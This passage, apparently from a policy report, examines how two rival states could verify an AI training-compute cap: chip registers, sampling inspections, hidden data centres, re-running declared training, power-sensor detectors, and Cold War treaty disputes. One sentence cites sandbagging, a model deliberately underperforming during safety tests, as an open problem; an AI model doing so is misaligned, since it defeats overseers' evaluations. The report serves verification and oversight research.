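Watching the Taiwanese factories that supply most of the world would not be enough either. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia accounts for half of the 33 million H100-equivalents sold this year, even 3% of its output is about half a million, nearly four times what A could safely hide. B would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories too. It could also track the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably prevent secret chip production for years.

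The high-technology alternative is to check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Several servers in different places can narrow the location to a region but not to a building, so the method is attractive for sites whose exact location a government would rather not reveal.

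The key is the weak point, because if A's engineers extracted it, they could load it into a cheap device that would answer the server from the declared site while the chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a leading intelligence service. They expected new chips with better protection to take at least two years to develop, and more than another year to make up a large part of the world's stock. A secure processor could instead be fitted next to each existing chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anybody opens it. The processor might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Fitting it requires physical access to every chip, so this method works only for chips that governments have already found.

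Those forecasts date from November 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes much the same position in its 2026 *Summary*, which says that inspections could begin almost at once but location reports still need better protection against tampering. Harack and colleagues add a reason to doubt that new features built into chips will ever satisfy two rivals. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so B would have to trust the company that made it. Devices installed outside the chip can be made with older methods that both sides could supervise, and might be ready after several months of concentrated work. It seems sensible for A and B to begin with serial numbers and inspectors and add location reports later.

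### Checking the register by random sample

Inspectors don't need to see every chip. Suppose A has declared N chips and secretly moved D of them elsewhere. If an inspector picks one entry at random and asks to see that chip, the chance that it is there is 1 - D/N. The chance that n such picks all find their chip, so that B notices nothing, is (1 - D/N)^n. B has to decide the highest chance of missing a diversion that it will accept, called b, and can then solve for the number of checks:

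n = ln(b) / ln(1 - D/N)

For a register of 1,000,000 chips:

| Missing chips (D) | Checks if b = 5% | Checks if b = 1% | Time those chips need for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 44 | 230 days |
| 10,000 | 299 | 459 | 6.3 years |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 63 years |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the size of the register. When b is 5%, they need close to 3N/D checks. A high cap reduces the number of checks. Under a cap of 10^27, inspectors can concentrate on the top row of the table, because a thousand stolen chips would be useless for a forbidden run. Under a cap of 10^24, the same thousand chips could complete a forbidden run in only 23 days, and inspectors would have to make about 3,000 checks to find the theft.

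The formula works only if B chooses the chips and A learns the choice too late to respond. Twenty-nine chips drawn from the whole register might be in 29 buildings, and checking 29 chips in one building would reveal little about the others. So A would have to stop moving any chips as soon as B named its sample. Inspectors would also have to tell a real chip from an empty casing with the right serial number, for instance by having each chip run a short test at full speed.

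Chips also break. If 1% of A's million chips were away for repair, 10,000 entries would fail a check even if A were honest, so one missing chip would not prove that A had cheated. The treaty could require A to keep broken chips in a store where inspectors can count them, and to record any that it destroys in their presence.

Sampling cannot detect chips that A never declared. If A registers a million chips, keeps them all where they should be, and hides another 129,000 in a disused mine, D is zero and inspectors would find nothing wrong even if they checked all million.

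### Watching between visits

An inspection shows where a chip was on one day, but A needs time to use the chips it diverts, so B can schedule inspections to detect the diversion before A finishes. If A removed 129,000 of a million chips, it would need 180 days to complete a forbidden run, and 22 random checks a month would give B a 95% chance of noticing within the first month. If A removed half a million, the run would take 46 days, but five checks would give B the same chance. With monthly visits, B could then have as little as two weeks to react.

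Cameras and seals can shorten the delay. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras pointed at the chips, guards on the perimeter, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. All are available now and expose little of what a data centre does, since a camera records racks and doors, not code. A seal can't stop a theft, so somebody has to be ready to act when one is broken. A location report repeated every few minutes is the high-technology equivalent, and it depends on the same secret key.

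Monitoring would take fewer cameras if AI chips were kept at fewer sites, so governments could encourage universities and small companies to house their chips in shared data centres while still owning and using them. Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues, also advise governments to keep AI chips away from military bases, where inspectors are least welcome.

### Searching for sites that nobody declared

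Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centres as separate from checking what declared ones do. They count national intelligence as one of their main sources of assurance, though they consider its effectiveness unclear, and rank satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

It would be hard to hide 129,000 chips in one place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s, with their servers and network equipment, draw about 150 megawatts, so 129,000 would draw about 190. A site that size would have been the largest known AI data centre in September 2024, when the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Building one takes substations, cooling plant and months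 of deliveries. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work for sites of more than 50,000 chips.

A would therefore do better to split its stock across many sites. Twenty-six sites of 5,000 chips would each draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and several hundred ordinary data centres already draw more than 10 megawatts. Training one model across distant sites loses some speed, but Scher and Thiergart argue that even a 30% higher cost would not deter a state set on cheating, and Harack and colleagues assume the loss will be minimal. Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so after two years the same hidden computing power would need about 40% as much electricity.

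These estimates leave out the added risk of detection from splitting. Each extra site needs staff, deliveries and fast connections to the others, which gives B another chance to notice something, and a single insider might know where all the sites are.

B could use electricity records to find sites with a heavy, constant load. But A's government may control the grid data, and a data centre that draws 190 megawatts could be mistaken for an aluminium smelter. A hidden site could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors produce from tens to low hundreds of megawatts each, so a state with a nuclear navy already has suitable technology.

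Teague and colleagues tested whether remote sensing could detect a difficult case, 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found the waste heat would usually be invisible from space. A current of about 0.17 metres per second would keep the surface from warming by more than 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation, and most open coasts have faster currents. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, which normally means inside the other state's territorial waters. The hum of the transformers would also be hard to tell from a wind farm's.

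An undersea data centre would be much easier to spot during construction than once it is running. Only 20 or 30 ships in the world can lay suitable power cables, and satellites can follow them. Once in use, the site would need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and many common faults need a technician to unplug something. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would do better to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Those sites are easier to build and run, though perhaps easier to find once they are working.

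If a hidden site is easiest to find during construction, A would do best to build one before the treaty starts. B should therefore collect and store images of A's territory well before signing, so that its analysts can later check when a suspicious building went up and what arrived there.

Records of sales and shipments can reveal missing chips even when nobody knows where they went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in storage or in China. Customs offices also classify and time the same shipment differently, so a mismatch is a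 reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. Researchers found the Malaysian gap using public statistics, and governments that required sellers to report every shipment could track chips much better.

A state can use its own satellites and intelligence services, known as **national technical means**, without another state's permission, but a treaty can protect them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten arms control clauses that forbid interference with the other side's monitoring and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two parties. A and B should include both kinds of clause in their agreement. If A put a roof over a loading yard, a ban on deliberate concealment would let B object without first proving what was underneath. Harack and colleagues think that national technical means can expose an incomplete declaration, but not the details of what a rival's chips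 are computing.

With a cap of 10^27, these methods together give B a fair chance of finding a single large site, but it is uncertain whether B would find 26 small ones. With a cap of 10^24, satellites and electricity meters would not help B find a stock as small as 129 chips.

### Who does the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared inspection regimes using an Uppsala University database of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members relied on inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-state treaties. They suggest that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such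 as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

On this evidence, A and B would inspect each other and would need a common institution only if more states joined. They could still monitor continuously, as such institutions do. The study doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because it came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and counts what treaties provided for, not whether the provisions caught violations. Governments also chose these arrangements for missiles, warheads and chemicals, which change more slowly than AI.

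Andersson Sundén and colleagues also see recruitment as a difficulty. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap matters less for counting chips, which takes patience and some knowledge of hardware, than for judging what the chips compute.

### Three inspections or seven

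Inspections will always leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the American and Soviet negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government saw each visit as an opportunity to spy.

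Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The two sides never closed the gap, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. They also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap of four inspections a year was not the only obstacle to a full ban.

The arithmetic for A and B depends on the same kind of choice, because physics doesn't determine the acceptable chance of missing a diversion (5%) or the minimum breakout time (180 days). B's legislature could insist on a year, or on a 1% chance of missing a diversion, without any new evidence about A. A year would cut the number of hidden chips B could tolerate from 129,000 to about 63,000, and the search would have to find sites half the size. A 1% chance would require about 50% more checks.

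Opponents of an agreement can exploit the possibility of hidden sites. During the test-ban debates, scientists realised that a country might muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. The method could work, but its practicality depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces it would leave. Critics assumed the easiest conditions and treated the possibility as fatal to a ban. A critic of the compute cap can likewise always imagine another mine that might hide a data centre or another reactor that might power one.

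Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, worries that doubt and restricted access reinforce each other. B asks for more access to settle its doubts. A restricts access because it fears B will use the data to learn how fast A can mobilise its chips or when its laboratories run experiments, and B's doubts grow. Better data-analysis software makes both checking and spying more effective. Daley proposes joint technical trials before governments fix their positions, to measure what each method detects and what it leaks. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, but it took two decades. A and B could start smaller, by each hiding a cluster of known size for the other to find.

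### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of violations. These inspections look like a strong tool for settling doubt because the accused state cannot veto them.

A request for an inspection is a formal accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has cleared its opponent, which may request an inspection in return. Inspectors are quite likely to find nothing even when the state is guilty, because the host can keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, long enough to empty a small laboratory. The accuser must also present its evidence, which can expose an intelligence source, and the organisation's council may consider making it pay if the request was abusive.

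Governments have used less confrontational options. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the convention's experts to help identify the poison. In 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but none went on to request a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that such inspections tend not to happen when a great power protects the suspected state. Their article gives no examples, but Syria, which Russia protected, fits. The right to request an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though it is impossible to know how much. After almost thirty years of disuse, the first request would look like a major escalation.

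If A and B are great powers, they would probably be even more reluctant. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest letting an anomaly in the monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. The parties would have to agree on the triggers in advance, and they would get false alarms. Annual inspection quotas have a better record. New START, the last American-Russian treaty on nuclear arms, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason, and the two made more than 300 between them. Those inspections were limited to declared bases, so B would need a quota it could use at any address to find hidden chips.

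Suppose A has 1,000 buildings with enough power to hide 5,000 chips, and 26 of them do. By the sampling formula, a quota of 20 random inspections would have a 41% chance of finding at least one of the 26. If B's intelligence could narrow the list to 200 buildings that still included all 26, the chance would rise above 90%. Satellites and customs records are therefore useful to B if they rule out most of the buildings without hidden chips, even if they never identify a hidden site.

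## Checking what declared chips are used for

Suppose B's inspectors have checked A's register and found all one million declared chips in place. A could still switch them from running chatbots to training and exceed the cap in 23 days. B therefore needs evidence of what the chips compute, and A has to supply it without revealing its model weights, its code or its customers' conversations.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, an American research institute, say B has to establish that A did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, and that the chips did no other large job. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle establish all three and also help find hidden chips, so a cheat would have to get past every layer in use.

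### The six layers

| Layer | What it observes | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that a chip runs | Everything on the chip, if someone breaks the protection | On sale, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data moving between servers or out of a cluster | Messages, answers and parts of the model | Designs and early pilots |
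| Analog sensors, such as power meters | How hard the chips work, and in what pattern | Little beyond the type and amount of work | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Whatever an employee knows | Could start quickly |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Answers outside the agreed topics | Could start quickly |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and hackers can reach | Anything, without the target's consent | Already operating |

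The chips themselves could supply the fullest evidence. One existing feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither has to show the other. A chip with both features could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a given model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic.

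But A controls the building where the chips sit, and perhaps the company that made them. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its rival AMD's versions of such features. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Today's confidential computing also works poorly with the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers.

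A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. That data includes users' messages and the model's answers, so a tap that sent everything to B would help B spy on A. Designers therefore want taps to send out only hashes, which are short strings computed from the data. A cannot alter the data later without changing the hash, and B cannot recover the data from the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that also removes hidden signals, such as tiny variations in timing, through which A could send the results of undeclared work past the tap. A small team of engineers should be able to build a demonstration device in a few months. Tapping the links between neighbouring chips would be much harder, because manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware.

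Analog sensors are the least intrusive of the technical layers. A power meter can show that A's chips were busy, and perhaps that they were training, but it reveals nothing about the data or code. This makes sensors easier for A to accept, but B has to combine them with some other way of checking what A declared.

Evidence from people needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that A let employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared, and that B's inspectors regularly meet those employees in person, so that A cannot easily silence them. An engineer who knew that a run was three times the declared size could simply tell the inspectors. Large models involve many possible witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google 1,254 for Gemini.

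AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside the staff and question them could make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of such methods unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. AI Frontiers is probably right about a company trying to deceive its own government, but a government that runs the project itself can pick a small team and jail anyone who talks. AI will also make the team smaller as it takes over engineering work. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A could remove that training, but the people who did so would be potential witnesses.

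What a state's intelligence services find is hard for other governments to check.

### Re-running part of a declared run

Suppose A declares a training run of 5 x 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. B could check the claim by repeating random pieces of the run, an idea that computer scientists call proof-of-learning. The check could go like this:

1. During the run, A saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. It sends B a hash of each file and keeps the files. From then on, A cannot rewrite its records unnoticed.
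2. After the run, the two sides draw some of the intervals at random.
3. A brings the files for those intervals into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers in a guarded room. B supplies and operates the machines, while A controls the room and what leaves it.
4. The cluster checks the files against the hashes. It then starts from one saved copy, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the outcome with the next saved copy.
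5. B learns only whether the intervals matched.

The sampling formula for chips also gives the number of intervals to test. If A falsified one interval in twenty, 59 random tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval. Shorter intervals take less computing to test. If the run is divided into 1,000 intervals, 59 tests would repeat about 6% of it, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 reference chips almost two years. With 100,000 intervals, 59 tests would take the cluster a week. A would then have to store 100,000 copies of the model, or 200 petabytes if the weights fill two terabytes, but disks are cheap compared with chips.

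Random tests are unlikely to catch a forger who changes a single interval. A could secretly train a much stronger model and insert it as the next saved copy in an otherwise honest record, and testing 59 of 100,000 intervals would almost certainly miss the one with the switch. B could have the cluster run a quick quality test on every saved copy, then repeat the interval in which the model improved most. Baker and colleagues warn that A could also design code or data to produce convincing records of training that never took place, and they list detecting such forgeries as an open research problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposed mechanisms, also describes proof of training as still needing research and development.

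Even an honest run will not repeat exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently. The cluster therefore has to accept near matches without accepting fakes. *DiFR* (2025) tested how well this works for inference, using three open models and deliberately wrong settings. When the checker's hardware and software closely matched the provider's, the method reliably caught large and small deviations. On different hardware, it still caught a model whose weights the provider had compressed to save computing, but it sometimes missed tiny changes of setting. That gives B a reason to use the same type of chip as A, even if A's own industry makes it and B suspects a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues propose that A convert its code so that B can repeat part of the check on B's hardware.

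Researchers disagree about whether two rivals can ever vet one computer together. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides verify. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that researchers should largely stop trying to build chips that both rivals trust. Nuclear arms control experts spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

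In Cankaya's design, each side puts its own computer in a sealed room at A's site. Both computers repeat the same work, and a result leaves only if their outputs match. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light. If B's computer were set up to cause a mismatch on purpose, the failure could signal one bit of information to B, so the parties would agree on a maximum rate of faults. For governments that want something soon, this design looks more realistic than a jointly vetted data centre, although it still needs testing against skilled attackers.

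### Accounting for the rest of the chips

A successful re-run shows that the declared training took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. A's million chips can perform about 1.3 x 10^27 FLOP in a 30-day month, which is more than the cap. If the declared training and chatbot traffic account for only 60% of that, the chips may have been idle the rest of the time, or they may have done half of a forbidden run. The declared uses and any idle time therefore have to add up to the chips' total capacity.

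Baker and colleagues propose that B estimate the total from sensors and look for three signs of hidden work: A's declared jobs take longer than they should, the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't match the jobs.

The estimate's error is large enough to matter. One current pilot aims to infer an H100's computing from its power draw to within 10%. If that error applied to all of A's million chips, A could hide the work of 100,000 of them. B's 180-day standard tolerates about 129,000 unaccounted chips of every kind, so the metering error would take up more than three quarters of the allowance and leave only about 29,000 for hidden sites. If A had two million chips, the metering error alone would exceed the allowance.

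A might also declare all its computing but misreport training as inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that during training, chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor on a chip's power cables to tell training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy. When they mixed decoy inference into a light form of training that adjusts only a small part of a model, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power at each model update raised it to at least 90%.

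Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' built-in counters and got similar results, with accuracy of 98% on ordinary work and as low as 43% on the best-disguised work. Built-in counters are cheap because every data centre already has them, but B would be relying on readings from A's own machines.

### The pilots of 2026

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in Sheffield, England, describes its pilot of the re-running method in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR's comparison method on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It covers inference, which is easier to re-run than training because each answer is a short, separate piece of work.

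The best published error rates for a sensor come from a single H200 that Amodo hosts. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, with the chip running a model or sitting idle, and had it raise an alarm at anything else. Earlier detectors had learned what training looks like, so an operator could evade them with a disguise their designers had not foreseen. Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training behind five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

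One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean 2.7 million a day across A's million chips. B could ignore isolated alarms, since a forbidden run would set off tens of thousands of sensors for months. A more serious limit is that Kimpson used only a small model on one chip. The experiment also did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

The recordings of permitted work can also be sabotaged. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the detector missed every stretch of one kind of hidden training. Permitted work set off fewer alarms, and the detector still caught undisguised training, so the detector would have seemed to work in a routine test. To prevent this, B would need complete control of the chips while making those recordings.

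Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test of a whole system under attack. The startup is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what kind of work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute's own experts will attack it using a plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are embarrassing. Lucid has 18 months for the project and says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Scaling up from 16 chips to 100,000 is an unsolved problem.

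These efforts are small. Work on securing re-running servers and installing taps is behind schedule, according to a status report by Amodo that Lucid cites. Nobody had begun attacking a re-running system to test it. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo and is seeking British government support for the field, estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that about 15 engineers worldwide work on the subject full time and that total spending to date is under £15 million. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Milton's figures suggest that this effort has hardly started.

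There has been some political movement. On 24 November 2026, the non-profit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Baker and colleagues' layers seem to fit these categories, with interviews and inspections as oversight, the re-running of declared work as proof, and taps and meters as infrastructure. The paper commits neither government to anything, and the researchers acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. It is useful because it gives negotiators from both countries a shared vocabulary in advance.

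### Rules that hardware can and cannot check

Shih and colleagues also discuss how to turn a general aim into a claim that someone can check. The size of a training run is the clearest case, since the re-run and the power accounting both provide direct evidence about it.

B could also check which model A is serving to its users. Participants at the AViD workshop thought this feasible with current methods, and there is commercial demand for it because customers want to know they are getting the model they paid for. An inspector can rerun a random sample of queries on the declared model and see whether it gives the same answers. Alternatively, a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof would show that a particular model gave an answer without revealing the model. Such proofs have taken many orders of magnitude more computing than producing the answer itself, but the gap has narrowed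 considerably in the past two years.

If a treaty required safety tests before release, the trusted cluster could also run the tests, record a hash of the model that passed, and later confirm that A was serving that model unmodified. This would show that the model passed, but not that the test was good. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse during a test, among the open problems of evaluation.

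Rules about use are harder to check. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work, such as running a covert influence campaign. The hardware and the model would both look right, so someone would have to read the outputs. Cankaya proposes that AI inspectors read random samples inside the sealed room. This might work for large influence campaigns, if the two governments could agree on what counts as one.

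Hardware checks are almost useless for enforcing a ban on a kind of research. An experiment of 10^22 FLOP would take 100 reference chips a little over two days. Those chips are one in 10,000 of A's declared stock, far too few for a power meter with a 10% error to detect. The ban on efficiency research that Scher and colleagues propose therefore rests on domestic law and on evidence from people, which a determined government is best placed to suppress. An honest party could give up this research without ever knowing whether its rival had done the same.

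Even the rule that B can check best, a cap on total training compute, is becoming a less reliable limit on what A's AI can do. Better algorithms and short follow-up runs are part of the reason. Another is that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, also gain from the computing they use while they work, especially when many copies work together. A cap on training does not count that computing. A could obey the cap, run agents on its million chips, and end up with more capability than it would get from a larger model on fewer chips.

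Since no fixed limit on compute can hold indefinitely, Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems closely enough that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Cankaya goes further and concludes that taps should record enough to identify every piece of work the chips do, so that the parties can change the rules later without changing the hardware. A and B could then add limits on agents to their cap. But the safety of A's secrets would depend every day on the taps and the sealed room, and few governments would accept this until hostile experts had tried hard to break both.

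## Deciding that a breach has occurred without a judge

Suppose A's inspectors now visit B, which has declared a million reference chips. They pick 299 entries from the register at random and find that 30 of those chips are not where B said they were, which suggests that about 100,000 of the million are missing. B replies that it moved them for reasons of national security and refuses to explain further.

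A can prove that B has not accounted for the chips, but can only suspect that B is using them for a forbidden training run. Someone has to decide quickly whether the failure to account for them is enough to establish a breach, because 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 230 days.

### Four routes to a finding

Governments without a court have used four ways to decide whether a breach has occurred. One state can judge for itself, the parties can argue in a joint commission, a technical secretariat (the permanent staff of a treaty organisation) can report what its inspectors saw, or a political body of member states can vote.

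| Route | Who can block it | What a finding permits |
|---|---|---|
| One state decides alone | Nobody | That state's own response, which others may not accept as lawful |
| Joint commission | Either party, by withholding agreement | Whatever both parties agree to, such as a correction |
| Technical secretariat | The accused, by shutting inspectors out, or the states that renew its mandate | Nothing directly, but governments can cite it when they act |
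| Vote of a political body | Any state with a veto, or a large enough minority | Whatever the treaty lists, such as loss of voting rights or a report to the UN Security Council |

Most real disputes pass through more than one of these.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its own territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help run a nationwide defence. In July 1983 the United States detected such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia.

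The ABM Treaty had a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts in private. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, which drew on a leaked American report, the American representative, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that a radar in Siberia broke the treaty. The Soviet side answered that the radar would track spacecraft. But in an internal note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Communist Party official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

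By 1988 the United States had been complaining about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for five years. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar and refused to conclude any new agreement on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end a treaty. In private, American officials looked for a way to let the Soviets back down. The most plausible outcome, according to the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, was that the Soviets would dismantle the radar, reuse part of their investment, and join in a statement about the treaty.

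The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered in October 1988 to turn the site into an international space research centre. A year later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation and announced the radar's demolition. Asia Times credits steady American pressure for the reversal. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed to another motive, since the radar had helped President Ronald Reagan justify an American missile-defence programme and the admission removed that argument.

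The commission played only a modest part, giving Washington a place to put the charge on record. Moscow did not admit the breach until six years later, when it wanted other things from the United States. Washington could wait because a radar takes years to build and satellites can photograph it the whole time, whereas a training run can finish sooner and out of their sight.

Some Reagan officials wanted to scrap the commission. Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" when the real problem was violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Yet the Carter administration had reported in 1979 that in every case it had raised there, either the Soviets had stopped the activity or later information had eased the concern. Both accounts are believable, because a private forum can clear up misunderstandings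 and stop minor cheating but can do little when a government's leaders have chosen to break the rule.

### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which put American inspectors at Votkinsk, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. The United States began privately raising doubts about a Russian cruise missile in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014.

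Russia denied the American charge that it had violated the INF Treaty and said it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. American officials replied that they had given more than enough detail to identify it (Arms Control Association, *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*). The treaty's joint commission met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years (Reif, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*, 2016).

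In late 2017 the United States published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. A year later ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, explained how it thought Russia had disguised the breach. The treaty let a state test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. According to ODNI, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

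A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed using the commission to let Russia support its claim that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. Russia displayed the launcher and canister near Moscow in January 2019, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not prove how far the missile could fly. NATO governments had already endorsed the American finding. In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which ended that August.

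Washington was free to reach its own finding, and it persuaded its allies. But it had no inspectors to send, and it would not publish everything its intelligence agencies knew. Leaving the treaty also freed Russia to deploy such missiles openly. A could easily end up in the same position if its case against B rested on an intercepted message it could not show anyone.

### Naming the culprit in Syria

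In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. It drew on the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention. The investigators blamed the Islamic State group for some attacks and the Syrian armed forces for three others. In October 2017 they also blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun.

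Russia, Syria's ally, rejected these conclusions. The investigators' mandate needed periodic renewal, and Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia vetoed renewal on 24 October, 16 November and 17 November 2017. On 16 November, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the investigation. The mechanism closed the next day.

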